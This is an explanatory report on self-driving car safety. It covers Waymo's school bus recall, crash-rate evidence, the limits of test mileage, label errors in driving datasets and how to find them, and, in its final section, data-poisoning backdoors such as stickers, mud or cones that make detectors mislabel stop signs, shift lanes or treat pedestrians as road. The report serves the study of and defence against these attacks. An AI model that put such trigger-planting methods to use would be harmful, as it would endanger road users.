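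On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a software fix had adequately addressed their running of school bus stop signs. The agency wrote that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the fix, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

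The majority of incidents could have occurred after the fix even if the rate per mile had dropped. Only three months passed between the August release and the end of the update, but almost a year passed between the update and the query, and the fleet's mileage grew. The agency's statement does show that the fix did not end the problem.

### Correcting every car at once

A shared model also has a large advantage, because one update can correct every car. The whole fleet had new software eight weeks after the first event that Waymo attributes to the fault, which is faster than any authority could change the habits of 3,000 human drivers.

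Austin's police compared Waymo less favourably with human drivers. About 98% of the people ticketed for passing a school bus in the autumn term did not receive a second ticket, while Waymo received two dozen. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because it treats the fleet as a single driver and a fleet meets far more school buses than any person does. Other drivers in Austin collected more than 7,000 tickets. Waymo believed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Checking this would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered, and Waymo has published only that its cars handle thousands of such encounters a week. Still, the police have a point that a ticket usually changes how a person drives, and a ticket to one robotaxi ought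 to change how the whole fleet drives.

Engineers can correct a fault quickly only if they know its cause. Waymo's engineers could identify two competing priorities and reverse them. If a fault comes from corrupted data, engineers may see only that the car sometimes misbehaves, with no rule to reverse. An update that treats the wrong cause will reach every car as quickly as a correct one would.

A company that does not yet have a remedy can still withdraw its whole fleet from a dangerous situation, but only once someone has recognised the danger. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and the company then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It filed recalls over closed freeway lanes and over intersections where police direct traffic (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual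 traffic control*, 2026).

### Robotaxi crash rates

The best evidence against treating corrupted training as an urgent danger is that the largest robotaxi fleet crashes much less often than human drivers do. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Clubic gives the company's comparison with human drivers over the same distance:

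| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93% | 86 |

Waymo produced these figures, and they depend on its estimate of what human drivers would have done. It applies an upward correction of 32% to the human injury figures to account for crashes not reported to the police. Without this correction, the robotaxis' injury rate would still be more than 70% below the human rate. Robotaxis also drive empty between rides, when they have no occupants who could be injured. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a further criticism, that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the gap may only reflect automatic emergency braking. This matters for comparing technologies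 but less for a pedestrian, who shares the road with the old cars too.

An outside study had similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The injury crash rate was 81% lower. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. To make the comparison fair, the researchers counted only the 22% of the companies' reported crashes that they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They could not calculate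 rates for other companies, which do not have to publish their driverless mileage.

These results make it unlikely that Waymo's current software has a common and serious fault, but they are much weaker evidence against a fault that affects few people. A 93% reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians, or 86 fewer crashes, implies that human drivers would have had about 92 and that Waymo had about six. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, and wheelchair users face the same risk as others, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.09 injury crashes with wheelchair users in 271 million miles. A robotaxi ten times as dangerous to wheelchair users would be expected to have about 0.9. It would have a 40% chance of having no such crash over that distance, and a single one would hardly stand out.

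### What test miles can prove

The same difficulty applies to fatal crashes, which are rare even among human drivers. Let p be the probability of a fatal crash in one mile, and assume that each mile carries the same independent risk. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a record this clean would have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company must therefore drive 300 million miles without one. One fatal crash along the way raises the requirement to about 474 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made this argument well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

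NHTSA estimated that US roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in the first nine months of 2025, according to School Transportation News. A fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. Waymo's total mileage is now close to that, but the company does not yet consider it sufficient to report fatal crashes separately.

Waymo also accumulated those miles with many versions of its software. It added 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace one version would need a year and a half to reach 300 million. The versions in the school bus recall were current for eleven weeks. At two million miles a week, they can have driven at most about 22 million miles, so even with no deaths, those miles would only have shown that the versions caused fewer than about 14 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Earlier miles are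 still some evidence about a new release, since most of the software carries over, but they shouldn't count in full, because the August release introduced a fault that had not appeared before.

For a backdoor, 300 million test miles may prove nothing. Suppose a car meets the trigger q times per mile and then fails dangerously with probability f, so that the backdoor causes qf failures per mile. If the test cars meet the trigger m times without failing, and m is fairly large, the same reasoning as before gives an upper bound on f of about 3/m. If they never meet it, f can be anything up to 1, which means the car might fail every time it meets the trigger.

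Suppose the trigger appears by chance once in a billion miles. Then 300 million test miles have a 74% chance of containing no trigger. The bound from the test is still correct for ordinary traffic, because a car that fails once in a billion miles easily meets a target of one failure in 100 million. But the bound assumes that future miles resemble the test miles, and an attacker can make them different. If someone puts the trigger on a street that a fleet of Waymo's size passes 500 times a day, the fleet would encounter it about once every 1,100 miles, nearly a million times as often as by chance. The failure rate measured in the test would then no longer predict how often the cars fail.

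When corruption is accidental, no attacker chooses when it takes effect, so chance encounters during testing are more likely to expose it in proportion to the harm it does. Testing can still miss faults that appear when conditions change. Miles driven in July include few school buses picking up pupils, a company may expand into a city with more wheelchair users or different road works, and compounding errors can take a car into situations that no test included.

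Developers can stage rare events on a track or in simulation instead of waiting for them. This greatly reduces the mileage needed for any situation they think of, but they cannot stage a trigger they don't know about. The four-hour session in Austin suggests that even a known situation is hard to cover, because violations followed within days or weeks.

### Test data with the same fault

Tests on recorded data can cover far more situations than a fleet meets in a month, but a test set built with the training set's class list cannot reveal a missing class, as in the wheelchair case. The worse detector can even score higher. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set use wheelchairs and have no label. A detector that misses only those ten gets a perfect score, while one that finds all 10,000 is marked down for ten false alarms. A company that picks the highest-scoring model would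 put the more dangerous one in its cars.

More data from the same source would not help. Random labelling mistakes tend to average out as a test set grows, but a class missing from the source will also be missing from every new recording, so a larger test only makes the company more confident in the wrong result. A simulator trained on the same recordings may have the same gap.

Real collisions are harder to miss, because they do not depend on an annotator's class list. But a dangerous manoeuvre that ends without a collision is counted only if someone notices it. Waymo's own monitoring picked up an early school bus incident on 22 September 2025, and its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent. The incidents would not have appeared in crash statistics, since there were no collisions. Most of the public evidence came from a school district's cameras, which had no connection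 with Waymo's data. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the known violations are probably a small part of the total, because many places have no such cameras on their buses. No one outside the company, including Koopman, has a count from those places.

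## How much harm do ordinary errors in labels and demonstrations do?

Annotators make mistakes in every large driving dataset. The number of mistakes matters less than whether they follow a pattern. A detector can learn to find pedestrians from labels with many scattered errors, but a few hundred errors on the same kind of pedestrian can train it to miss those pedestrians.

A label can be wrong in four ways. If an annotator leaves an object out, training treats it as background. If the box is in the wrong place, the detector may learn to estimate an object's distance or width incorrectly. If the class is wrong, such as a cyclist labeled as a pedestrian, the prediction stage can forecast that a cyclist will move at walking pace. If a box is drawn around nothing, the car can learn to brake for no reason.

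### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that a training set contains 10,000 pedestrians and that 200 of them, or 2%, have no label. The detector outputs a probability p that a pedestrian is present, and training uses the usual logarithmic loss. If a share q of some kind of pedestrian has labels, the average loss on that kind is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = q. An ideal detector therefore reports the share of such people that the annotators labelled.

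If the 200 missing labels are spread at random, q is about 0.98 for every kind of pedestrian. A detector that reports a pedestrian whenever p exceeds 0.5 still finds everyone.

Now suppose that 250 of the 10,000 people are partly hidden by parked cars, and that all 200 missing labels belong to them. Only 50 of the 250 have labels, so q is 0.2 and the detector misses all 250, whereas the annotators missed 80% of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would let the detector find these people, but it would also cause more false alarms everywhere else.

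A real detector would probably find some of the hidden pedestrians, because it carries over some of what it learns from fully visible ones. Random errors average out only where there are enough examples. If a dataset contains five wheelchair users and annotators miss 20% of all people at random, there is a 6% chance that at least three of the five have no label.

Someone who corrupted labels on purpose would choose a pattern, but ordinary annotation produces patterns too.

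### Errors in real driving datasets

In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) tested an error-finding tool called Fixy on 46 scenes published by the ride-hailing company Lyft, with labels from a leading commercial vendor. They found errors in 32 of the scenes. The errors included unlabelled vehicles that were moving within 20 metres of the recording car. A full audit of a 15-second scene from their own organisation's data found 24 objects that the labellers had missed for the entire scene.

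The most thorough count so far is in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (September 2026). Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had crowdworkers relabel four well-known datasets, two of which, KITTI and Cityscapes, show street scenes. Three workers in turn marked every object they could find in an image, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people voted on the class of each object. The number of labelled objects rose by 5% in Cityscapes and by 60% in KITTI, from 39,597 to 63,348. In KITTI, the number of labelled pedestrians rose from 4,487 to 7,381, and the number of labelled seated people from 222 to 1,030.

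The 60% needs some unpacking. KITTI's makers marked parts of many images "don't care" and labelled nothing there, whereas the new annotators labelled everything. Most of the other additions are small. Adding up the published counts for KITTI's training and validation images gives this picture:

| KITTI objects counted | Missing | Misplaced box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22,710 | 7,167 | 1,026 |
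| Outside "don't care" regions | 6,650 | 6,698 | 1,021 |
| Outside those regions and at least 40 pixels high | 545 | 2,301 | 704 |

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing labels are the main kind of error in all four datasets. For KITTI, this is true only if the "don't care" regions are counted. Outside them, misplaced boxes are just as common as missing labels, and among larger objects they are four times as common. The 545 larger objects without a label equal about 1.4% of KITTI's original boxes, close to the 2% in the example above.

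Small objects still matter. In KITTI's camera images, an adult about 30 metres away is 40 pixels high. A car travelling at 50 km/h can stop in a little over 20 metres, so distant people matter mostly at higher speeds. But a box can also be small because most of the person is hidden. A child 15 metres away matters at any speed, yet if a parked car hides all but the child's head, the visible part is only about 12 pixels high.

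Even the new labels are incomplete, although the project paid for 5,000 hours of annotation across the four datasets. Experts checked 600 KITTI images and found that the original labels missed 41.5% of all visible objects and the new ones missed 11.6%.

### Why annotation goes wrong

Carelessness explains only part of this. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. The companies ranged from a carmaker to the firms that label its data. They identified 18 recurring problems from about 50 hours of interviews.

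Many labelling errors begin with the instructions. One interviewee complained of guidelines that ran to 140 pages. Another recalled that nobody had defined which pedestrians were "relevant", or whether a person on a scooter counted, so annotators decided for themselves. Carmakers pass their requirements to suppliers, who pass them on to labelling firms, and the firms may not learn what the labels are for. One project used a list of classes from the United States that had no entry for trams. Annotators also tended to approve whatever an automatic labelling tool suggested. When no one told them about their mistakes, they repeated them in the next batch.

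Most of these causes produce systematic errors, because everyone who works from the same faulty guideline makes the same mistake. Four practitioners who later reviewed the list for Saeeda and colleagues counted systematic mislabelling, vague instructions and missing edge cases among the most damaging problems. Their view agrees with the arithmetic, but it is opinion rather than measurement, and the study contains no error rates. The researchers also dropped any problem that came up three times or fewer, which may have excluded rare but dangerous ones.

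### What the errors do to training

Random errors do surprisingly little damage to average scores. In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) corrupted 20% of the training labels in BDD100K, a large collection of US driving images. They deleted a quarter of these labels, moved a quarter, gave a quarter the wrong class, and copied the last quarter onto other images, where they marked no real object. One detector's mean average precision fell from 52.1 to 50.3. A larger detector's score fell further, from 56.8 to 52.9, perhaps because it had more capacity to memorise the errors.

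This is good evidence that scattered errors are tolerable, within limits. Only 5% of the labels were missing, all the images showed clear weather in daytime, and an average over all objects is weak evidence about any one group. The experiment did not include systematic errors.

Correcting the labels of a well-annotated dataset brings a similarly small gain. When Penquitt and colleagues trained three detectors on their improved Cityscapes labels, scores on the improved validation labels rose by 0.4 to 1.5 points. On KITTI, training on the improved labels instead of the original ones raised one detector's score by 34.1 points when it was tested on the improved labels and lowered it by 44.0 points when it was tested on the original ones. A detector learns whatever convention its labels follow, including treating certain regions as empty.

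### What the errors do to test scores

A test set with the same gap in its labels as the training data can favour the worse detector, as in the wheelchair case. This can happen even when only some of a group's labels are missing. If the test data match the parked-car example, a perfect detector finds the 200 unlabelled people, and the test counts them as false alarms. The faulty detector raises no false alarms and is penalised only for missing the 50 hidden people who are labelled. It therefore gets a higher F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, at 99.7% compared with 99.0% for the perfect detector.

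The KITTI results show how far a score can depend on the labels. Penquitt and colleagues took detectors trained on the original labels and scored them against both sets:

| Detector | Trained on KITTI | Score on old labels | Score on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |

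Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that looks for whatever objects a text prompt names, moved from fourth place to first because many of its correct detections had counted as false alarms under the old labels. The order of the models hardly changed on the other three datasets, so a faulty test set does not always lead a company to pick the wrong model.

Missing labels can't fully explain the collapse of the other three, because RT-DETR's score also fell from 80.2 to 44.4 on large objects, few of which lacked labels. The two groups of annotators probably drew boxes and separated classes differently. Each class also counts equally in the average, so a rare class such as seated people has a large influence. The score of 78.5 therefore probably measured agreement with KITTI's annotators as much as the ability to detect objects, and the lower score doesn't show that RT-DETR misses most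 of the traffic in front of it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the car-parts maker Bosch, warns that poor test labels can make a network look either better or worse than it is.

### Faulty demonstrations

In behaviour cloning, a recorded driver's bad habit acts like a wrong label. Suppose that at a certain stop sign 70% of recorded drivers stop and 30% roll through at 8 km/h. What an ideal model learns depends on how the developer trains and uses it:

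- With a squared-error loss on speed, the best prediction is the average, 2.4 km/h. The car creeps through the junction every time, which none of the drivers did.
- If the model assigns probabilities to separate actions and the car picks one in proportion, it rolls through 30% of the time.
- If the car always takes the most probable action, it always stops.

The third design can break the law more often than the drivers it learned from, even though it looks safest, because it always does what most of them do. If 60% of drivers roll through, the car rolls through every time. Similarly, a model trained with an absolute-error loss learns the median speed, which is above the limit on a road where more than half of drivers speed.

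Drivers are more likely to roll through a junction without stopping when it looks empty. For example, 30% might do so overall but 60% at quiet junctions. A car that copies the most common action would stop properly wherever there is traffic, including in most tests, but roll through when the road looks clear. The road also looks clear to the car when its detector has missed a cyclist, so it would roll through then.

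Some faults in demonstrations are easier to find than missing labels, because the recording contains the evidence. A developer with a map of stop signs can search the logs for every approach in which the speed never reached zero. Deleting those recordings would leave the model with few examples of quiet junctions, so it is probably better to keep them and correct the speed. Such searches work for clear rules such as stop signs and speed limits. To find cases of following too closely in rain or passing a cyclist with too little room, someone must first decide how much distance is enough.

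These results were calculated for ideal models, not measured on a car. A real planner may also have hand-written rules or a validation layer that overrides the behavior it copied from demonstrations.

### Finding label errors

Nobody can recheck millions of labels by hand, so researchers have built tools that rank labels by how suspicious they look and leave a person to decide which are wrong. A tool's recall is the share of the real errors that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real errors.

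The simplest tools use the loss. A trained detector tends to disagree strongly with a wrong label, so a label with an unusually high loss deserves a second look. Schubert and colleagues prove when this works for wrong classes. Suppose that there are C classes and that annotators choose a wrong one at random with probability p. A model that has learned how the labels are distributed gives the correct class a probability of about 1 − p and each wrong class about p/(C − 1). Correct labels therefore have the lower loss as long as

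p < (C − 1)/C.

With two classes, this means that fewer than half the labels can be wrong, and this limit has to hold for each kind of object, not just on average. In the parked-car example, if the two classes are "pedestrian" and "background", 80% of the labels for hidden people are wrong. The 200 omissions then look normal, while the 50 correct labels have a high loss. A reviewer who checked the highest-loss labels first would inspect the 50 correct ones, and a script that deleted high-loss labels would remove them.

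On real data, Schubert and colleagues confirmed 96 errors among the loss method's 200 most suspicious cases in KITTI. Of these errors, 75 were boxes that should not have been there, often around objects hidden behind something like a bus, and none was a missing label. In the 2026 benchmark of real errors, the loss method had 25% recall and 21% precision on KITTI. Listing the detections that matched no label, most confident first, had 62% recall and 57% precision. The best method for KITTI found only 48% of large, clear-cut errors, and about two-thirds of its flags were false.

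A second approach checks for consistency over time. Fixy runs a trained detector on the lidar data and links its detections from frame to frame. It learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are normal for each class. If the detector finds an object with the size and steady speed of a truck that has no human label, Fixy puts it near the top of the list. In the fully audited scene, it found 18 of the 24 missing objects, although one scene is a small basis for an estimate. It also found a motorcycle close to the car, visible for less than a second between other vehicles, that both the labelling firm and an internal audit had missed.

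Fixy relies on the detector detecting objects that the annotators missed, and on those objects resembling the ones they labelled. Kang and colleagues note that their own detector, trained on audited data, did better than the public detector trained on Lyft's noisy labels. If a company trains the detector on data in which wheelchair users are never labelled, the detector doesn't report them, so Fixy has no inconsistency to find.

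A newer method, described in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025), trains a network on deliberate label errors. The researchers randomly deleted labels, changed their classes or added false ones, and the network learned to find these changes by comparing the altered labels with an ordinary model's predictions. On Cityscapes, it found 95.8% of 3,106 simulated errors, with a precision of 40%. On 459 real errors in the same dataset, recall fell to 70.4% and precision to 6.6%, so a reviewer would check about 15 flags for each confirmed error.

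Even the 70.4% may be too high, because the list of 459 errors came from reviewing the suggestions of this network and one older method, and so leaves out errors that both missed. For the same reason, some of the false alarms may be real errors that no one had confirmed yet. The drop from simulated to real errors is to be expected, because the method assumes that the original labels are clean and that mistakes occur at random across objects, while real annotators' mistakes concentrate on objects that are hard to see or that the guidelines describe badly.

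### Training with the errors left in

The alternative to finding errors is to make training less sensitive to them. The logarithmic loss becomes very large when a detector confidently disagrees with a label, so a wrong label can have a large effect on the weights. A robust loss limits this penalty. For example, the absolute error is 2(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the labelled class, so it never exceeds 2.

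The absolute error has a useful property. Added up over all C possible labels, it always comes to 2(C − 1), whatever the model predicts. Let L be the loss on the correct label, and suppose that a share η of labels changes at random to one of the other classes. The expected loss is then

(1 − η)L + η/(C − 1) · [2(C − 1) − L] = [1 − ηC/(C − 1)] · L + 2η.

If η is the same for all objects and below (C − 1)/C, the factor in front of L is positive and constant, so the model that performs best on the noisy labels also performs best on clean ones.

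Both conditions fail for the people behind parked cars. With two classes and η = 0.8, the factor is −0.6, so training rewards the model for misclassifying them. Robust losses can also keep the model from learning to recognise rare kinds of pedestrian, because they change the weights only slightly when the model gives a label very low probability, whether the label is wrong or correctly marks a pedestrian the model has not yet learned to recognise.

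Developers can also keep annotators' disagreements in the labels instead of settling each one by majority vote. Penquitt and colleagues trained detectors on the vote shares, so an object might be labeled 70% car and 30% van. One detector's confidence became more accurate on all four datasets, and another's on only two. The method relies on annotators disagreeing about the difficult cases, so it cannot help when all of them overlook the same person.

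Developers can correct errors that follow a pattern by using a small set of trusted labels to measure the pattern. Careful annotators relabel a sample, and developers compare it with the ordinary labels to find how often each class is mistaken for another or missed. They then build these rates into the training. In a small example from the relabelling project, annotators saw a suggested class for each object and tended to accept it. For 1,000 objects in a dataset, 11 people chose a class without any suggestion, which took about twice as long. In Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, suggestions had raised the suggested class's share of the vote by 7.0 percentage points. A correction fitted to half of those objects reduced the excess to 3.2 points over the whole 1,000. In Cityscapes, the excess fell only from 6.1 to 5.5 points.

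Trusted labels are not very expensive, since relabelling 10,000 objects at the annotation speeds recorded for KITTI would take somewhat over 100 hours before expert checks. The errors they can correct depend on how the developer breaks down the results. A random sample of 1,000 pedestrians from the parked-car example would contain about 25 partly hidden people, 20 of them without an ordinary label. Across the whole sample, 2% of labels are missing, so the developer would divide the detector's output by 0.98, raising its probability for a hidden person only from 0.20 to 0.204. If the developer calculates a separate rate for hidden people, 80% are missing, and dividing by 0.2 raises the same probability to 1.

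## How can planted training data make a car misread the road?

Annotation errors do most damage when they all fall on one kind of object. An attacker can deliberately create such errors and tie them to something that rarely appears in normal traffic. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this in *BadNets* (2017), one of the earliest studies of backdoors in neural networks. They added a small sticker to some of the stop signs in a set of US traffic-sign images, labelled those signs as speed limits, and trained a detector on the mixture. The detector recognised ordinary signs about as well as one trained on clean data, but it labelled more than 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed limits. It made the same mistake with a photograph of a real stop sign bearing a yellow sticky note, an error that could lead a car relying on the detector to drive past the sign without stopping.

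The fault also survived reuse. When the researchers retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by about 25%.

### Why a model learns a false rule

Suppose a training set contains ordinary pairs (x, y) and planted pairs (x′, y′), where x′ is an image with the trigger and y′ is the label the attacker wants. The attacker's aim is a model f that keeps both parts of this sum small:

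Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x′), y′).

When some training examples are planted, the total loss is the loss on the clean examples plus the loss on the planted ones. The clean part is small when the model behaves normally, and the planted part is small when the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. Ordinary training already minimises this sum, because it adds up the loss over all examples without distinguishing planted ones from clean ones. The attacker therefore only needs to change the data.

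If 1% of the training examples are planted, each with a trigger in the image and a wrong label, a model that follows only the true rules will disagree with the labels on that 1%. It can remove these errors by learning an exception for images that contain the trigger. Training favours the exception because it adds no errors on clean images, which lack the trigger. A clean test set cannot reveal the exception for the same reason.

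The model needs only a little spare capacity, meaning weights it doesn't need for the true rules. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 small images of handwritten digits. In the planted examples, they put a white 3 × 3 pixel square in one corner and changed the label to "0". One of the classifiers, logistic regression, has only one weight per pixel for each digit. The corner of a digit image is normally black, so the model can give those nine pixels large weights in favour of "0" without changing its answer for ordinary digits.

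In the same experiment, Khan and Abusaqer changed 20% of the labels at random, and logistic regression's accuracy fell from 90% to 83%. When they instead planted the trigger in 20% of the examples, accuracy fell by only 0.25 points, and the trigger worked on 98.8% of test images. A random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, tolerated random errors best, losing less than one point, but its backdoor worked every time. A model's tolerance for random label errors is therefore no evidence that it can resist a backdoor.

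Centred digits on a black background are much simpler than street scenes, where shadows, traffic and changing viewpoints can make a trigger harder to detect. Attack success rates vary more on driving data.

### Shifted lane lines

In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used patches of mud and traffic cones as triggers. These would look less odd than a white square to anyone who checked the data. Their method, DBALD, uses an image generator to blend the trigger into the scene. They planted triggers in 10% of the training images from two public datasets, CULane (mostly complex city scenes) and TuSimple (motorways). In the labels for these images, they removed the lane lines, rotated them, or shifted them sideways by 60 pixels.

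The results for shifted lanes on CULane, with mud as the trigger, were as follows:

| Lane detector | Clean accuracy without backdoor | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.0% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| ADNet | 85.5% | 82.4% | 68.2% |
| SCNN | 69.8% | 68.8% | 68.7% |
| RESA | 79.0% | 77.4% | 76.9% |

The attack's success rate on LaneATT is 74%, close to the model's accuracy of 74.2% on ordinary roads. Both measures count the lane points that fall within 20 pixels of a target position, which for triggered images is presumably the shifted lane. LaneATT therefore draws false lanes about as precisely as real ones, as do SCNN and RESA, so a 74% success rate doesn't mean that the attack fails a quarter of the time. Only ADNet resisted to some extent. On the motorway images, where lanes are easier to find, success in shifting them ranged from 72% to 94%.

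Poisoning far fewer images was nearly as effective. With triggers in 1% of the training images, the attack's success rate against LaneATT was 64%, and with 3% it was 72%. Liao and colleagues report that the 1% was 177 images, which implies that they trained on about a fifth of CULane. With 1% poisoned, LaneATT's accuracy on clean images was 75.3%, slightly higher than without poisoning, so the usual test did not reveal the attack.

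The original data contained few examples that contradicted the false rule. Liao and colleagues found cone-like shapes in only 129 clean images and mud-like patches in none. Thousands of correctly labelled road scenes with mud and cones would probably have weakened the backdoor, because they would have trained the model to mark lanes correctly when these objects are present.

Shifting the lane lines by the same number of pixels at every height in the image makes the lane appear to point in a slightly different direction. CULane's images are 1,640 pixels wide, so if the camera has a 60-degree field of view, a 60-pixel shift corresponds to about 2.4 degrees, or 0.85 metres at 20 metres. A car that steers for the middle of the lane 20 metres ahead would settle about 0.85 metres to one side. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 1.9 metres wide, the car has only 0.8 metres to spare on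 each side, so it would end up slightly over the line.

At 50 km/h, however, the car would reach a patch of mud 40 metres ahead in about three seconds, so it might begin to recover before it had drifted the full distance. On a motorway it would probably look further ahead, which makes the error larger. At 40 metres, the error is 1.7 metres.

On three of the four detectors, removing the lanes succeeded more often than shifting them. Liao and colleagues still consider shifted and rotated lanes more dangerous, because they change the car's path. This seems right, because a car that finds no lane lines has a reason to slow down or rely on its map, whereas a shifted lane looks like any other lane.

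In this study, the researchers also tested real objects, placing cones on four closed roads and photographing them by day and by night. The attack on the backdoored LaneATT model had a success rate of 57% on 100 of these photographs and 62% on 50 photographs of real mud. These samples are small, but they show that the backdoor can work outside edited images. The researchers ran the detector only on photographs and did not use it to steer a car.

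### Pedestrians labelled as road

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel in an image a class, such as road, pavement, car or person. A planner can use these labels to find free space, the area where the car may drive. If the model labels a pedestrian's pixels as road, the planner may choose a path through the pedestrian.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, planted this kind of error in models trained on BDD100K. They added a small, partly transparent shape to objects in the training images and changed the labels of those objects' pixels. Success is the share of the victim's pixels that the model assigns to the class the attacker wants. Clean performance is the overlap between predicted and labelled areas, averaged over classes and scored out of 100. Without a backdoor, their main model scored 63.2. In the main experiments, about 20% of the training images carried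 the trigger:

| Object the model should label as road | Attack success rate | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 94% | 63.1 |
| Bicycle | 80% | 59.4 |
| Pedestrian | 75% | 60.8 |
| Rider | 41% | 61.5 |
| Train | 1% | 61.9 |

With 5% of the images poisoned, the success rate for cars was still 88%.

Averages can hide such differences between victims. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, question the practice of reporting average success over randomly selected targets. They studied attacks on specific test images, but a single average for the segmentation attack would likewise have hidden the separate results for cars and trains.

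Zhang and colleagues attribute the attack's failure with trains to the dataset containing too few of them for the model to learn the false rule. Accidental corruption, by contrast, affects rare groups most, because they are the easiest to lose through missing labels. This evidence suggests that wheelchair users may be at greater risk from being carelessly left off the list of labeled classes than from a backdoor.

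Clean performance was sometimes lower with a backdoor than without one, by 2.4 points in the pedestrian experiment and 3.8 points in the bicycle experiment. A developer would notice the drop only by comparing the model with one trained on clean data, and a developer who had clean data would use it instead. Without that comparison, a score of 60.8 looks ordinary.

Counting pixels also doesn't show how much danger pedestrians are in. A 75% loss of pedestrian pixels could mean that every pedestrian loses three-quarters of their pixels, in which case the planner may still recognise an obstacle from the rest. It could also mean that the model erases three out of four pedestrians completely and leaves the fourth intact, so the car has no warning of the three. Large, nearby people also count for more in the score because they cover more pixels.

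Another version of the attack made the model label pavement as road in 93% of the affected pixels, which could lead a car to treat the pavement as drivable. A different version made the model see cars on empty road, with 98% success, which could make a car brake hard for no reason and be hit from behind. The researchers could also restrict the fault to the one car that carried the trigger, with 91% success, or to red cars that carried it, with 92% success, which would make the fault hard for an investigator to reproduce.

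Zhang and colleagues describe how someone could print a trigger and place it on a street, but they tested only digitally edited images.

### A fault in one configuration

Some networks can change their size while running. A SuperNet is a single set of weights that contains many smaller networks, called subnetworks, and the software chooses among them according to the conditions. A car driving slowly through a storm could use a large subnetwork that is accurate but slow, and switch to a smaller, faster one in clear weather. In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an attacker could confine a backdoor to one subnetwork in SuperNets that contain up to 10¹⁹ of them.

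Planted data alone does not confine a backdoor to one chosen subnetwork. When the researchers added a coloured square to 10% of the training images and trained in the usual way, the backdoor spread through the shared weights to all 1,000 subnetworks they sampled, so testing any one of them would have exposed it. VillainNet therefore also changes the training procedure. It rewards the chosen subnetwork for responding to the trigger and penalises the others for doing so, with larger penalties for those that differ more from the chosen one. This requires far more access than adding images to a dataset. The attacker would have to be an insider, break into the training computers or supply the pretrained network.

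The success rate of about 99% in the paper's summary fairly describes the results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small everyday photographs, where the average over twelve targeted subnetworks was 98%. On German traffic signs, the more relevant test, the attack succeeded 75.0% to 99.6% of the time, with an average of 94%. Accuracy on clean sign images was between 94% and 96%, compared with about 96% before the attack.

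According to the summary, finding the backdoor also takes 66 times as much computing. Oygenblik and colleagues got this figure by sampling 1,000 subnetworks in each of twelve experiments and counting those in which the backdoor was detectable. If it was detectable in 10 of the 1,000, a defender would have to test about 100 on average to find one. The twelve results range from 15 to 250. Their mean is 66, but a few high values pull it up, and the median is about 30.

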